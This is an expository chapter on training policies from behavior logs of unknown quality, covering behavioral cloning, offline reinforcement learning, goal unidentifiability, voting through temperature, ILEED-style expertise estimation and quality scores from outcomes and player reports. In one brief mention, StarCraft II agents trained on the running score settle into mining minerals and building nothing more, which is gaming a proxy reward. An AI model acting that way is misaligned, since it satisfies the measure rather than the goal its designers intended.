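# Learning good conduct from behavior logs of mixed and unknown quality

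## What a behavior log contains and what "good" can mean in it

A behavior log is a stored record of situations and what someone did in them, with no label for how good the behavior was. Game servers, remote-controlled robots, chat services and the web all produce such records in large amounts, and much of machine learning consists of training models to imitate the behavior in them. Language models start out this way, by predicting text that people wrote, and so do many robot controllers and game-playing programs. The person or program whose behavior is in the log is called the demonstrator. Some demonstrators are experts, some are beginners or tired, and a few mean harm. A model that learns to predict all of them learns the bad behavior along with the good. Researchers in imitation learning, where a model copies examples, and in offline reinforcement learning, where a model is trained to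 earn as much reward as possible, try to use the same data to train a model that behaves better than that mixture.

### Three kinds of log

A game engine can reconstruct from a match replay what each player saw, which command each one gave at each moment, and the result. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, trained networks on 800,000 replays of the strategy game of the same name. They used unfiltered ranked games from the publisher's online ladder, so the players ranged from casual gamers to professionals. Fewer than one percent of the replays came from the top players, at Masters level. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, used a log of the four-against-four game Bleeding Edge with 71,940 individual runs of play, totaling 9,875 hours. They sampled the screen ten times a second and paired the images with the player's use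 of twelve buttons and two joysticks.

In a robot demonstration, a person steers the robot remotely while software stores the sensor readings and the commands. For *Visible Touch* (2026), operators steered with a smartphone, and the log kept camera images, joint readings, magnetic sensor data and the state of the gripper. The team deliberately did not label task success, because the phone gave no such signal during recording and reviewing the recordings afterward had tilted the dataset toward shorter, less recoverable runs. They used 397 of the 400 demonstrations, leaving out three in which the robot never moved. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used collection called robomimic. For most of its tasks, six operators recorded 50 demonstrations each, and the team sorted the operators by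 experience into two "better", two "okay" and two "worse". Even good operators sometimes record poor demonstrations, and *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), a dataset of two-armed robot work, lists fatigue, inconsistent habits and momentary distraction as threats to its quality.

Chat logs store turns of text. LMSYS-Chat-1M, the corpus behind *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), contains one million conversations from 2023. Each has the model's name, a language tag, automatic moderation results for every message and a flag for the removal of personal data. None of these fields records how useful an answer was. Many of the users came to test and compare models, often with adversarial or explicit prompts. A web document usually has even less information attached, only an address and perhaps a date, and no record of whether the writer knew the subject or was honest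 about it.

### Basic terms

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines most of the following terms for robots, and they also apply to games and text. Let $s_t$ be the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action the demonstrator took in it. In a document or chat, the situation is all the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

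- Trajectory: one continuous run of situations and actions, such as one match or one conversation, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$.
- Policy: a rule $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The learner produces a policy, and a policy can also describe each demonstrator.
- Behavioral cloning: training a policy to predict the logged action, with the same treatment for every record. Over a log $\mathcal{D}$ it minimizes $-\sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi(a \mid s)$.
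- Reward: a number for how well one step went, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$.
- Return: the total reward over a trajectory, $G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; at $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum.
- Advantage: how much better an action should turn out than the average action in the same situation, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ throughout.
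- Offline reinforcement learning: finding the policy with the highest expected return, $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[G(\tau)]$, from stored data alone, with no new trials.

Offline reinforcement learning differs from related methods because it forbids new trials. "Off-policy" methods also learn from other agents' behavior, but they often collect more data while learning, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out.

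Cloning needs only situations and actions, but offline reinforcement learning also needs rewards, which someone has to choose. Vinyals and colleagues tried two rewards on agents that learned StarCraft II by playing it. One was the result of the match (1 for a win, 0 for a tie, −1 for a loss), and the other was the game's own running score, which rises as a player mines resources and falls as the player loses units. No agent learned to win a game under either reward, and most of those trained on the running score ended up keeping their first workers mining minerals and building nothing more.

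### Why cloning reproduces the mixture

Suppose that $k$ demonstrators appear equally often in every situation. The logged actions in situation $s$ then follow the average of their policies, $\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(a \mid s)$. With plenty of data, the cloning loss in that situation splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s) = H(\bar\pi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi)$$

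The entropy $H(\bar\pi)$ measures how varied the logged actions are, and the learner cannot change it. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the logged ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree, so the best possible clone is $\bar\pi$ itself. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that expected reward in a single decision is linear in the action probabilities, so the clone's expected reward is exactly the average of the demonstrators' and cannot exceed that of the best demonstrator.

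The behavior cloning loss does not depend on whether an action was wise or decent. If demonstrators insult a teammate in two percent of cases, the ideal clone does so at the same rate.

Mandlekar and colleagues built a simple dataset to test this. One experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions. In one, the robot placed a can in the correct bin, and in the other it tossed the can out of the workspace. Plain cloning on all 200 demonstrations succeeded 64 percent of the time. A variant with a memory of earlier steps reached 70 percent, although it comes close to perfect when trained on 100 good demonstrations alone. Both results on the mixed data are somewhat higher than the 50 percent share of good demonstrations, probably in part because the team reported the best checkpoint of each training run.

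The pattern holds with messier data. At the start of a Bleeding Edge match, players cross an island to one of three launch pads. The clone that Jelley and colleagues trained used the three pads in roughly the same proportions as human players, who favored the middle one. It reached a pad in only 56 percent of its attempts, which they attribute mainly to differences between the recordings and the live test. Clones also copy how people carry out a task, as well as what they choose to do. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained separate policies on demonstrations from robomimic's better and worse operators, using a task in which a robot fits a square nut onto a rod. Among successes that needed only one grasp, clones of the worse operators took 1.95 times as long from grasp to finish as clones of the better ones. The ratio in the human demonstrations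 was 1.74.

A real clone can also do worse or better than the average of its demonstrators. Over a long task, small errors lead it into situations that no demonstrator met, where it has little to copy. Mixing good and bad demonstrations can also hurt. When Guo and colleagues allowed 100 seconds per attempt, policies trained on 100 demonstrations, half from better operators and half from worse ones, succeeded 47 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for policies trained on the worse operators alone. The average of two groups should not fall below the weaker one, so the result for single decisions is at best a guide to long tasks. Zhang and colleagues showed that a clone can outplay its demonstrators if it strongly favors its most likely action, which amounts to taking a majority vote among them. Their chess models outplayed every player in the training data this way in two cases out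 of three. Such a vote helps when most demonstrators are right and their blunders differ, but it doesn't correct a bad habit that most of them share.

### Four meanings of "good"

Calling a logged episode "good" can mean at least four things: that the demonstrator acted with skill, that the episode ended in success, that the conduct was acceptable by some rule or norm, or that the behavior was typical of what people do. Behavioral cloning optimizes only for typicality. The other three require information that its loss does not contain.

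Some data collectors assess the different meanings of "good" separately. *RoboDrop* (2026), a method for cleaning robot data, uses a trusted reference set in which each episode was checked by hand for task completion, adherence to the standard procedure, and faults such as collisions or wasted motion. These checks roughly correspond to outcome, conduct and skill. More often, a log has at most one field for quality, and the reader has to guess which meaning it stands for.

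An operator's skill does not determine whether a recording shows success. In the can-tossing data, the same expert produced every failure on purpose, so a score for the operator would give all 200 recordings the same mark. Robomimic's inexperienced operators do get the nut onto the rod, but they need 357 time steps on average, while the experienced ones need 185. How much this slowness matters depends on the standard, meaning the rule or group's judgment by which behavior counts as good. Under a 25-second limit, Guo and colleagues needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the worse operators to match the better ones. Under a 100-second limit, they needed only 1.11 times as many, from the same recordings and trained policies. One robot dataset in *FailBench* (2026), a test of automatic judges, uses a scale from 0 to 9 on which 0 is a robot fault, 1 is a missed goal and 2 or higher is a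 success. A yes-or-no label for success would lose the differences among the eight successful grades, and an operator can hardly be blamed for a robot fault.

Skill and acceptable conduct are easy to confuse in games. Jelley and colleagues list both novice and malicious players as sources of behavior a game designer would not want. A novice may play badly without breaking any rule, while a player who sabotages teammates can be very skilled.

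A well-known case from professional play illustrates success without acceptable conduct. At a major Counter-Strike tournament in 2014, the Swedish team Fnatic was losing the deciding game of a quarterfinal by 3 rounds to 13. One of its players then climbed onto an invisible ledge, a flaw in the map, from which he could see and shoot across much of it. Fnatic won the next thirteen rounds and the game. The opponents protested, and Fnatic replied that the other team had used a similar trick. The organizers ordered the teams to play the whole game again, but Fnatic forfeited, and the game's developer later removed the ledge. A replay file with the final score would contain a remarkable comeback to win 16 to 13, and a good deal of skill, since the team had practiced the trick for two months.

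Typical behavior need not be good in any of the other senses. The typical player on the StarCraft II ladder is far from Masters level, and because nearly every match has a winner and a loser, about half of ordinary play ends in defeat. Explicit and hostile messages are fairly common in chat logs from model-testing sites, and few companies would want a model to write them. Even a tool for detecting such messages is built on a particular standard. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot platforms, compares two automatic toxicity classifiers. One gave higher rates for users' messages on four of the five platforms, and the other gave higher rates for models' messages on four of the five.

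### A worked example

The following invented log is small enough to work through by hand. It covers 100 episodes of a team game. In each episode, a player faces the same situation, a teammate in trouble, and does one of three things. The log records who won, and its win rates are the true ones. The reward, and therefore the return, is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The last column gives each action's advantage over the log's average.

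| Action | Episodes | Wins | Win rate | Share in the clone | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the teammate | 30 | 18 | 60% | 30% | +0.09 |
| Push on alone | 60 | 24 | 40% | 60% | −0.11 |
| Exploit a map bug | 10 | 9 | 90% | 10% | +0.39 |
| All episodes | 100 | 51 | 51% | 100% | 0 |

Behavioral cloning reproduces the proportions in the log, so it helps 30 percent of the time, pushes on alone 60 percent and uses the bug 10 percent. Its win rate is $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.51$, the same as that of the players it copied. Always taking the most likely action would lower the win rate to 40 percent, because most players push on alone. Offline reinforcement learning with wins as the reward would use the bug every time and win 90 percent of the time.

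Exploiting the bug wins most often, but some players would call it cheating, while others would say that whatever the game allows is fair. Nothing in the table, including the number of wins, settles that. Pushing on alone is best if "good" means typical, and helping is best if it means loyal to teammates. Skill is the hardest to judge from these numbers, since the bug might take months of practice or one video to learn, and a strong player may have had a sound reason to leave the teammate behind.

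Anyone who wants a better policy than the clone therefore has to choose a quality signal and a way to use it in training. The signal can come from the result of the match, a set of examples from trusted players, or a judge who looks at what the player did. It can also come from the learner's own performance. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) argues that human definitions of quality do not always fit what a robot can do, and uses the robot's own trial runs to look for weak demonstrations. Training can drop low-scoring records, give high-scoring ones more weight, feed the score to the model as an input, or turn the records into pairs of better and worse. The choice of signal and the choice of use are easy to confuse because a paper usually presents one of each as a single method. In the example, all four uses will push the policy toward the map bug, to different degrees,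 if the signal is winning, and away from it if the signal is a referee who rules the bug out.

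## What unlabeled behavior can and cannot reveal about quality

Behavior alone does not show what a person was aiming at, and an observer who does not know the aim cannot tell a skilled action from a failed one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even perfect knowledge of how a person acts is consistent with any goal, and argues that a preference for simple explanations does not narrow the choice. Methods that estimate quality from raw behavior therefore need an extra assumption. The most common one is that demonstrators act alike when they act well but make different errors.

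### The argument from goals and planners

The argument concerns one person with a reward function, which here stands for what that person wants. It runs as follows.

1. Behavior comes from a goal plus a way of pursuing it. Call the reward function $R$ and the way of pursuing it a planner, $p$. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so $\pi = p(R)$, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness.
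2. An observer sees only $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows $\pi$ in every situation, so further watching would add nothing.
3. Every goal fits the behavior. For any $R$ there is some planner that turns it into $\pi$, if only the trivial planner that ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$ regardless.
4. Opposite goals fit equally well. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats any reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. A person who wants to win and plays well behaves exactly like a person who wants to lose and goes about it in precisely the wrong way.
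5. Simplicity does not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and goal by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Anyone who has the pair can compute $\pi$ from it, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Some absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because a few lines of code are enough to build them from $\pi$. One describes a person who wants nothing and just follows $\pi$. Another describes a person who gets a reward of 1 for whatever action $\pi$ prescribes, 0 for anything else, and greedily collects it. The opposite pair $(-p, -R)$ adds only two minus signs to the original.
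6. The observer therefore needs some assumption about goals or planners that does not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

They illustrate the reversal with a hand of poker. Alice has very strong cards, and only one unlikely holding would let Bob beat them, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, so the better hand takes the money. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and trust his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both can explain the call. Someone who could inspect Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell which goal she had, provided they knew what its parts represented. Watching her play other hands would also help in practice, but only because observers already assume a great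 deal about how people think.

The fifth step is the most open to dispute. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of a person is the shortest, although its designer would already need to know that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal support, that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones because they have to specify every human bias in numbers. For example, in one experiment they cite, the digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. The reversal does not depend on this conjecture, and is enough by itself to cause problems for anyone who wants to rank behavior from best to worst.

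### What follows for logs

More data of the same kind will not solve the problem. Even a million extra replays would only improve the observer's estimate of $\pi$, and the argument already assumes that the observer knows $\pi$. Extra demonstrators do not help either. Each can have a different planner, so any shared goal can be combined with some set of planners to fit everyone's behavior, and reversing the goal and all the planners together leaves the fit unchanged. In the earlier example of the team game, players who exploit the map bug may want to win and know how, or they may want a fair match and be very bad at getting one.

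Many uses of logs are unaffected by the argument. Cloning only predicts actions, so it needs no assumption about goals. Once somebody supplies a reward, such as 1 for a win, a log that records wins can show which actions tend to earn it. Inferring goals does require an added assumption, but it can be modest. People guess each other's aims all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions. Their most serious result is a worst-case bound. For any policy a learner adopts, some reward function that fits the behavior makes the policy's shortfall at least half the largest possible. This result assumes that no reward function has been ruled out, and even a rough idea of how people err can rule out many.

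### When agreement is evidence

One such idea is that demonstrators all aim at roughly the same thing and miss it in different ways. If so, whatever most of them do is probably right. Suppose that three people each choose the right one of two actions 70 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

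The vote is right 78.4 percent of the time, and with eleven such people it is right 92.2 percent of the time.

The gain disappears when all three make the same errors. If they learned from the same teacher and always give the same answer, the vote is right 70 percent of the time, the same as each of them alone. If they share an answer half of the time and decide independently otherwise, the vote is right 74.2 percent of the time.

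Errors can also cluster in certain situations. Suppose that each person is right 90 percent of the time in three quarters of situations, but only 10 percent of the time in the remaining quarter, where a mistake is tempting. The average is still 70 percent. A vote of three is now right 73.6 percent of the time, and adding more voters can't raise that above 75 percent. Voting makes the tempting mistake more likely, because one person avoids it 10 percent of the time, while a majority of three avoids it only about 2.8 percent of the time.

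When there are many possible actions, the right one can be the most common choice without being chosen by a majority. If 30 percent of people choose the best of ten moves and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, each wrong move gets less than 8 percent, so the best move is clearly the most common in a large group. But if 40 percent make the same mistake, that mistake is more common than the best move. Agreement is therefore good evidence that an action is right when there are many possible mistakes and nothing draws people to a particular one. Agreement is also only evidence about error, and people sometimes choose differently because they hold different standards.

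### Majority votes in chess

A model that clones many people can take such a vote by itself. Its user only has to lower the sampling temperature $\tau$, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors likely actions. In the usual form, an action with probability $q_a$ gets the new probability

$$\frac{q_a^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b q_b^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$, the model takes each action as often as its demonstrators did. As $\tau$ approaches 0, it almost always takes their most common action.

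Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms everyone in its training data. They prove that a low temperature produces it in two idealized cases, both of which assume that mistakes are random. In the first, a single demonstrator usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. The best action is still the most frequent, so taking it every time removes the noise. In the second, each member of a group of specialists is perfect in some situations and random in the rest. With two specialists and four possible actions, the best action gets 62.5 percent of the probability and each wrong one gets 12.5 percent, whichever specialist is the expert in that situation.

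Human mistakes in chess are not random, so the experiments are a harder test. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on games from the chess site Lichess, each limited to players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data was the text of the games, without a board or the rules. Each model then played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of around 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not rise above its cap.

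The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Its moves matched Stockfish's top move 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. We would expect this if weak players mostly play sensibly but occasionally make serious blunders, each in different positions.

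Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data were less varied. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, while a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than carelessness. Moves in common positions did vary less in the higher-rated data, but this supports the explanation only weakly. There were only three models, and the measure covers mainly openings and endgames because positions in the middle of a game seldom repeat. If the explanation is right, a vote can remove random mistakes but will not find a move that most players at that level fail to see.

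### Estimating skill from who did what

A vote weights every demonstrator equally in every situation. If the log records who did what, a learner can try to work out which demonstrators to trust in which situations. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called ILEED. It needs an identity for each demonstrator, such as an account number, but no quality labels. It works in five steps.

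1. Give each demonstrator $i$ a list of numbers $\omega_i$ for how good they are at several unnamed skills, and give each situation a list $f(s)$ for how much each skill matters there. The learner has to estimate both.
2. Combine them into an expertise level between 0 and 1, $\rho_i(s) = \sigma(f(s) \cdot \omega_i)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. The same person can then be expert in one situation and hopeless in another.
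3. Assume that everyone mixes one shared best policy $\pi^*$ with random action. With $|A|$ possible actions,
$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\, \pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$
For continuous actions such as joint movements, low expertise instead widens the spread around the best action.
4. Adjust the policy, the skills and the situation lists together until the log is as probable as possible, by maximizing the joint likelihood $\sum_i \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s)$, where $\mathcal{D}_i$ holds the records of demonstrator $i$.
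5. Use the estimate of $\pi^*$ as the learned policy.

Setting every expertise level to 1 makes the method identical to plain cloning. Beliaev and colleagues show the difference between the two with an example of three situations and three actions. The entries below are the probabilities of the actions.

| Situation | Skills it needs | Best policy | Demonstrator 1 | Demonstrator 2 | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
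| A | first | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| B | both | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| C | second | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

The clone averages the two demonstrators. ILEED recovers the best policy in all three situations, because the log is more probable if demonstrator 2 has low expertise (about 0.14) in situation A and demonstrator 1 has the same low expertise in situation C.

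The data from situation A alone fit equally well if the best policy always takes the first action, demonstrator 1 has an expertise of 0.7 and demonstrator 2 has one of 0.1. Situation B rules this out. Neither demonstrator ever takes the first action there, and anyone who acted partly at random sometimes would, so both must have an expertise of almost 1 in B. Situation C shows that demonstrator 1 is weak in the second skill, so demonstrator 1 must have a very high score in the first skill to reach that expertise in B. With that score, demonstrator 1's expertise in A must also be almost 1, not 0.7.

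A lemma in the same paper generalizes this. Suppose that the learner knows $f$ and that each situation's skill list is a weighted sum of other situations' lists, $f(s_0) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_k f(s_k)$. A false policy can fit as well as the true one only if there are constants $C_0, \dots, C_r$, with $C_0 \neq 1$, that rescale the expertise levels and satisfy

$$\sigma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\rho_i(s_0)}{C_0}\right) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_k\, \sigma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\rho_i(s_k)}{C_k}\right)$$

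for every demonstrator $i$ at once. If no such constants exist for any situation, the best policy is the only answer. Each extra demonstrator adds another equation for the same constants to satisfy, so false solutions become less likely as the group grows.

The lemma also requires that everyone visits every situation and that people err as step 3 describes. In practice the learner has to estimate $f$ too, so the guarantee does not carry over directly. The lemma does not conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because step 3 is a normative assumption that everyone has the same aim and that every departure from it is noise.

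ILEED beat the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, raising reward by 7 percent on average and 60 percent at most. Some of the clearest wins came from simulations in which the demonstrators' mistakes were random by design. In one grid world with obstacles, nine of ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. ILEED earned a reward of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, and cloning earned 0.18. In another simulation, each of three demonstrators had mastered one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED earned 0.70 and the best demonstrator 0.44. A version of ILEED that assigned each demonstrator a single skill level for all situations earned only 0.19. Letting skill depend on the situation helped in only this one of the four main experiments.

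The gains on human data were smaller. On the robomimic task of fitting a nut onto a rod, ILEED succeeded 66.4 percent of the time on average over seven mixtures of operators, against 61.6 percent for cloning with a memory of earlier steps. The two methods tied at 78 percent with data from all six operators. In chess endgames, Beliaev and colleagues sorted players into five rating bands and treated each band as one demonstrator. The estimated expertise rose with every band, from 0.921 to 0.933, although the top two were practically equal. This is encouraging because these were real human mistakes, but the ratings had already separated strong players from weak ones.

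### Mistakes that follow a pattern

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticize ILEED for treating error as randomness, since a person may struggle with one skill in a consistent way. They also note that the skill estimates can go wrong when demonstrators visit different situations, that fitting everything at once can be unstable, and that a policy trained only on a log has no way to recover when it drifts into unfamiliar situations.

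They tested this with simulated robots. Each of six demonstrators mixed actions from a fully trained controller and an early, poorly trained one, with the good controller's share ranging from 10 to 90 percent. ILEED did slightly better than cloning on two of the four robots and worse on the other two. On a four-legged walker, Pan and colleagues' own method scored 6,085 and ILEED scored 1,428. Their method was also trained on its own runs in the simulator, and ILEED was not, so the gap does not measure the harm from assuming that errors are random. The evidence for instability is mixed as well. On a swimming robot, ILEED's reward fell from 345 at its best checkpoint to 17 at the end of training, but plain cloning had a similar drop, from 329 to 21.

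Pan and colleagues' method replaces random action with an unknown second policy. It trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each record. Because the demonstrators differ only in how they mix the two policies, this separates the records into two groups, but it cannot show which group is the good one. A demonstrator whose actions are 90 percent good may be rated 10 percent good, with everyone else's share reversed too. This is the reversal Armstrong and Mindermann described. To correct it, Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check five records, though checking one worked about as well. So few labels are enough partly because the data came from exactly two policies, which the classifier told apart with more than 99 percent accuracy when the demonstrators' shares varied widely. Human behavior is unlikely to divide so clearly into two policies.

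*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that every demonstrator intends the best action but carries it out imprecisely, with a bell-shaped error that is narrow for experts and wide for amateurs. Unlike ILEED, VILD learns a reward function and trains its policy by trial in the environment, so it is not an offline method. It ranked ten simulated demonstrators accurately and scored 4,559 on a running robot, compared with 1,244 for the best older method. When the size of the errors depended on time and on the strength of the movement, which the model does not allow for, a basic version fell from 1,848 to 1,159. The full version, which draws more often on the demonstrators it rates highly, fell only to 4,394. These errors were still centered on the right action, so the test did not cover errors that all demonstrators make in the same direction.

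*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025), by two of ILEED's developers, models such habits by assuming that each demonstrator pursues a slightly wrong goal, $r_i = r + \epsilon_i$, and acts with some randomness. In a simulated moon landing with noisy demonstrators, ILEED earned 1.06 times the best demonstrator's return and the new method earned 1.18 times. When the demonstrators were also biased, ILEED earned 0.84 times the best demonstrator's return and the new method earned 1.34 times.

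Beliaev and Pedarsani's method can correct biases that differ from person to person, but not a bias that everyone shares. Behavior depends on the reward $r$ and each demonstrator's bias $\epsilon_i$ only through their sum $r + \epsilon_i$, so adding something to $r$ and subtracting it from every $\epsilon_i$ leaves the fit unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they cannot guarantee recovering the true reward. The practical version of their method also penalizes large individual biases, which pushes any shared bias into $r$, where it is treated as part of the goal.

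### A shared bad habit in the worked example

The 100-episode log of the team game contains such a habit, since most players push on alone although helping the teammate wins more often. The vote that corrected weak chess players' mistakes therefore makes this clone steadily worse as $\tau$ falls. Its win rate drops from 51 percent at $\tau = 1$ to 45 percent at $\tau = 0.5$, where it pushes on 78 percent of the time, and to 40 percent near $\tau = 0$.

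ILEED also requires data on who took each action. Suppose the log comes from two groups of players, regulars and newcomers, and each group counts as one demonstrator. The totals for each action are the same as before.

| Group | Help | Push on alone | Map bug | Episodes | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 20 | 50 | 0 | 70 | 32 | 46% |
| Newcomers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 63% |

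The newcomers do all three things equally often, which exactly matches ILEED's model of someone with no expertise. The regulars never use the bug, and someone acting partly at random sometimes would, so their expertise must be almost 1. Under the model, the best policy is then the same as the regulars': help 29 percent of the time, push on 71 percent, and never use the bug. That policy wins 46 percent of its matches, fewer than the plain clone. This answer fits the data perfectly and no other fits as well, so the lemma's guarantee of a unique answer does not prevent the poor result.

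Judged by wins, ILEED has ranked the two groups in the wrong order. The map bug only partly explains this. Without the bug episodes, the newcomers still win half of their matches, because they push on alone less often. A referee who bans the bug would approve of one part of ILEED's answer, but would have no reason to prefer pushing on to helping. Reversing the ranking would give a policy that wins more often, but only information from outside the actions, such as the column of wins, can justify the reversal.

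## Outcomes, trusted examples and judges as sources of quality scores

A quality score is a number, measured or estimated, for how good a piece of logged behavior is. Scores can come from outcomes, trusted examples or judges, and each source relies on its own assumption. The sources also differ in granularity, which is the size of the unit being scored. A unit can be a token, an action, a segment, a trajectory or a whole demonstrator.

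### Outcomes

The result of a match or of a robot's task is often the easiest score to obtain. Using it assumes that better behavior leads to better results. This may hold on average, but a single result also depends on luck, teammates and opponents. In the example log of the team game, 24 of the 51 winning episodes come from players who pushed on alone, the action with the lowest win rate. In 12 other episodes, a player helped the teammate and the team lost. A result also covers the whole trajectory, so a blunder in a winning match gets the same score as the move that won it.

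Ratings reduce the effect of luck by combining many matches. Under the Elo system, which chess and many online games use in some form, a player rated $R_A$ has an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400})$ against a player rated $R_B$, and gains points by doing better than that. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76 percent. But a rating applies to the player as a whole, so a strong player's worst move gets the same score as their best. Measures of progress, such as a robot's distance from its target, can score every step. However, someone has to choose the measure, and a poor choice can lead to behavior like that of the StarCraft II agents that did little but mine minerals.

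Other measures are based on how the demonstrator moved rather than on the result. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, rank robot demonstrations by the total power in the frequencies of the gripper's path, on the theory that clumsy operators make jerky movements. They tested this on robomimic's task of moving a can, where operators are graded from 1 (worse) to 3 (better). The half of the demonstrations with the least power had an average grade of 2.53, compared with 1.99 for a random half and 2.67 for the best possible half.

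It is doubtful that smoothness explains this. For each coordinate $x$ of a path with $T$ steps, a standard identity (Parseval's theorem) gives

$$\sum_{\Omega} |X(\Omega)|^2 = T \sum_{t=1}^{T} x(t)^2$$

where $X(\Omega)$ is the strength of frequency $\Omega$. The left side is the score that Sojib and colleagues define. The right side does not depend on the order of the positions, so a smooth path and a random shuffle of the same points score the same. It does grow with the number of steps, and robomimic's less experienced operators take longer. The method may therefore work mainly because it prefers short demonstrations.

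### Reports from other players

Game developers also collect players' opinions about conduct. The best-documented case is League of Legends, a game between two teams of five. For *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, Blackburn and Kwak (2014) gathered 10.9 million reports about 1.46 million players in North America, Western Europe and South Korea. After a match, players could report anyone who had played in it under one of ten headings, such as verbal abuse or dying on purpose. Once a player had hundreds of reports, the developer, Riot Games, combined up to five of the reported matches into a case for the Tribunal, a panel of volunteer players. The volunteers saw the chat, scoreboard, result and reports, and voted to punish or pardon.

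A report mainly shows that somebody was annoyed enough to click a button. Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015), in *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, studied the same data and found a median of one report per match, even though every match in the data had at least one and either four or nine other players had been exposed to the behavior. Several things besides conduct affected who reported whom:

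- Requests. Opponents benefit when a player dies on purpose or helps them, and they seldom report it. The odds that they did were about 16 times higher when the word "report" appeared in the chat that both teams can read. Some of this difference may be due to worse behavior, which would prompt both the request and the report.
- Team loyalty. Both teams see an offensive player name equally well, but in 23,966 matches only opponents reported one, and in 16,339 only teammates did.
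- Defeat. Accused players had lost more than half of the matches in question. Those reported for dying on purpose or helping the enemy had won fewer than 15 percent, but such behavior also causes defeats.

The Tribunal pardoned 14 percent of accused players in Western Europe, 15 percent in South Korea and 19 percent in North America, despite hundreds of reports against each player. Kwak and colleagues expected more pardons for players on losing teams, since frustrated teammates might have reported them unfairly, but they found fewer. Perhaps those reports were justified, or perhaps the volunteers, who could see the match result, were also swayed by it. Blackburn and Kwak found that the verdicts also depended on how well the accused and the other players had performed, so even this carefully built conduct label partly reflects skill.

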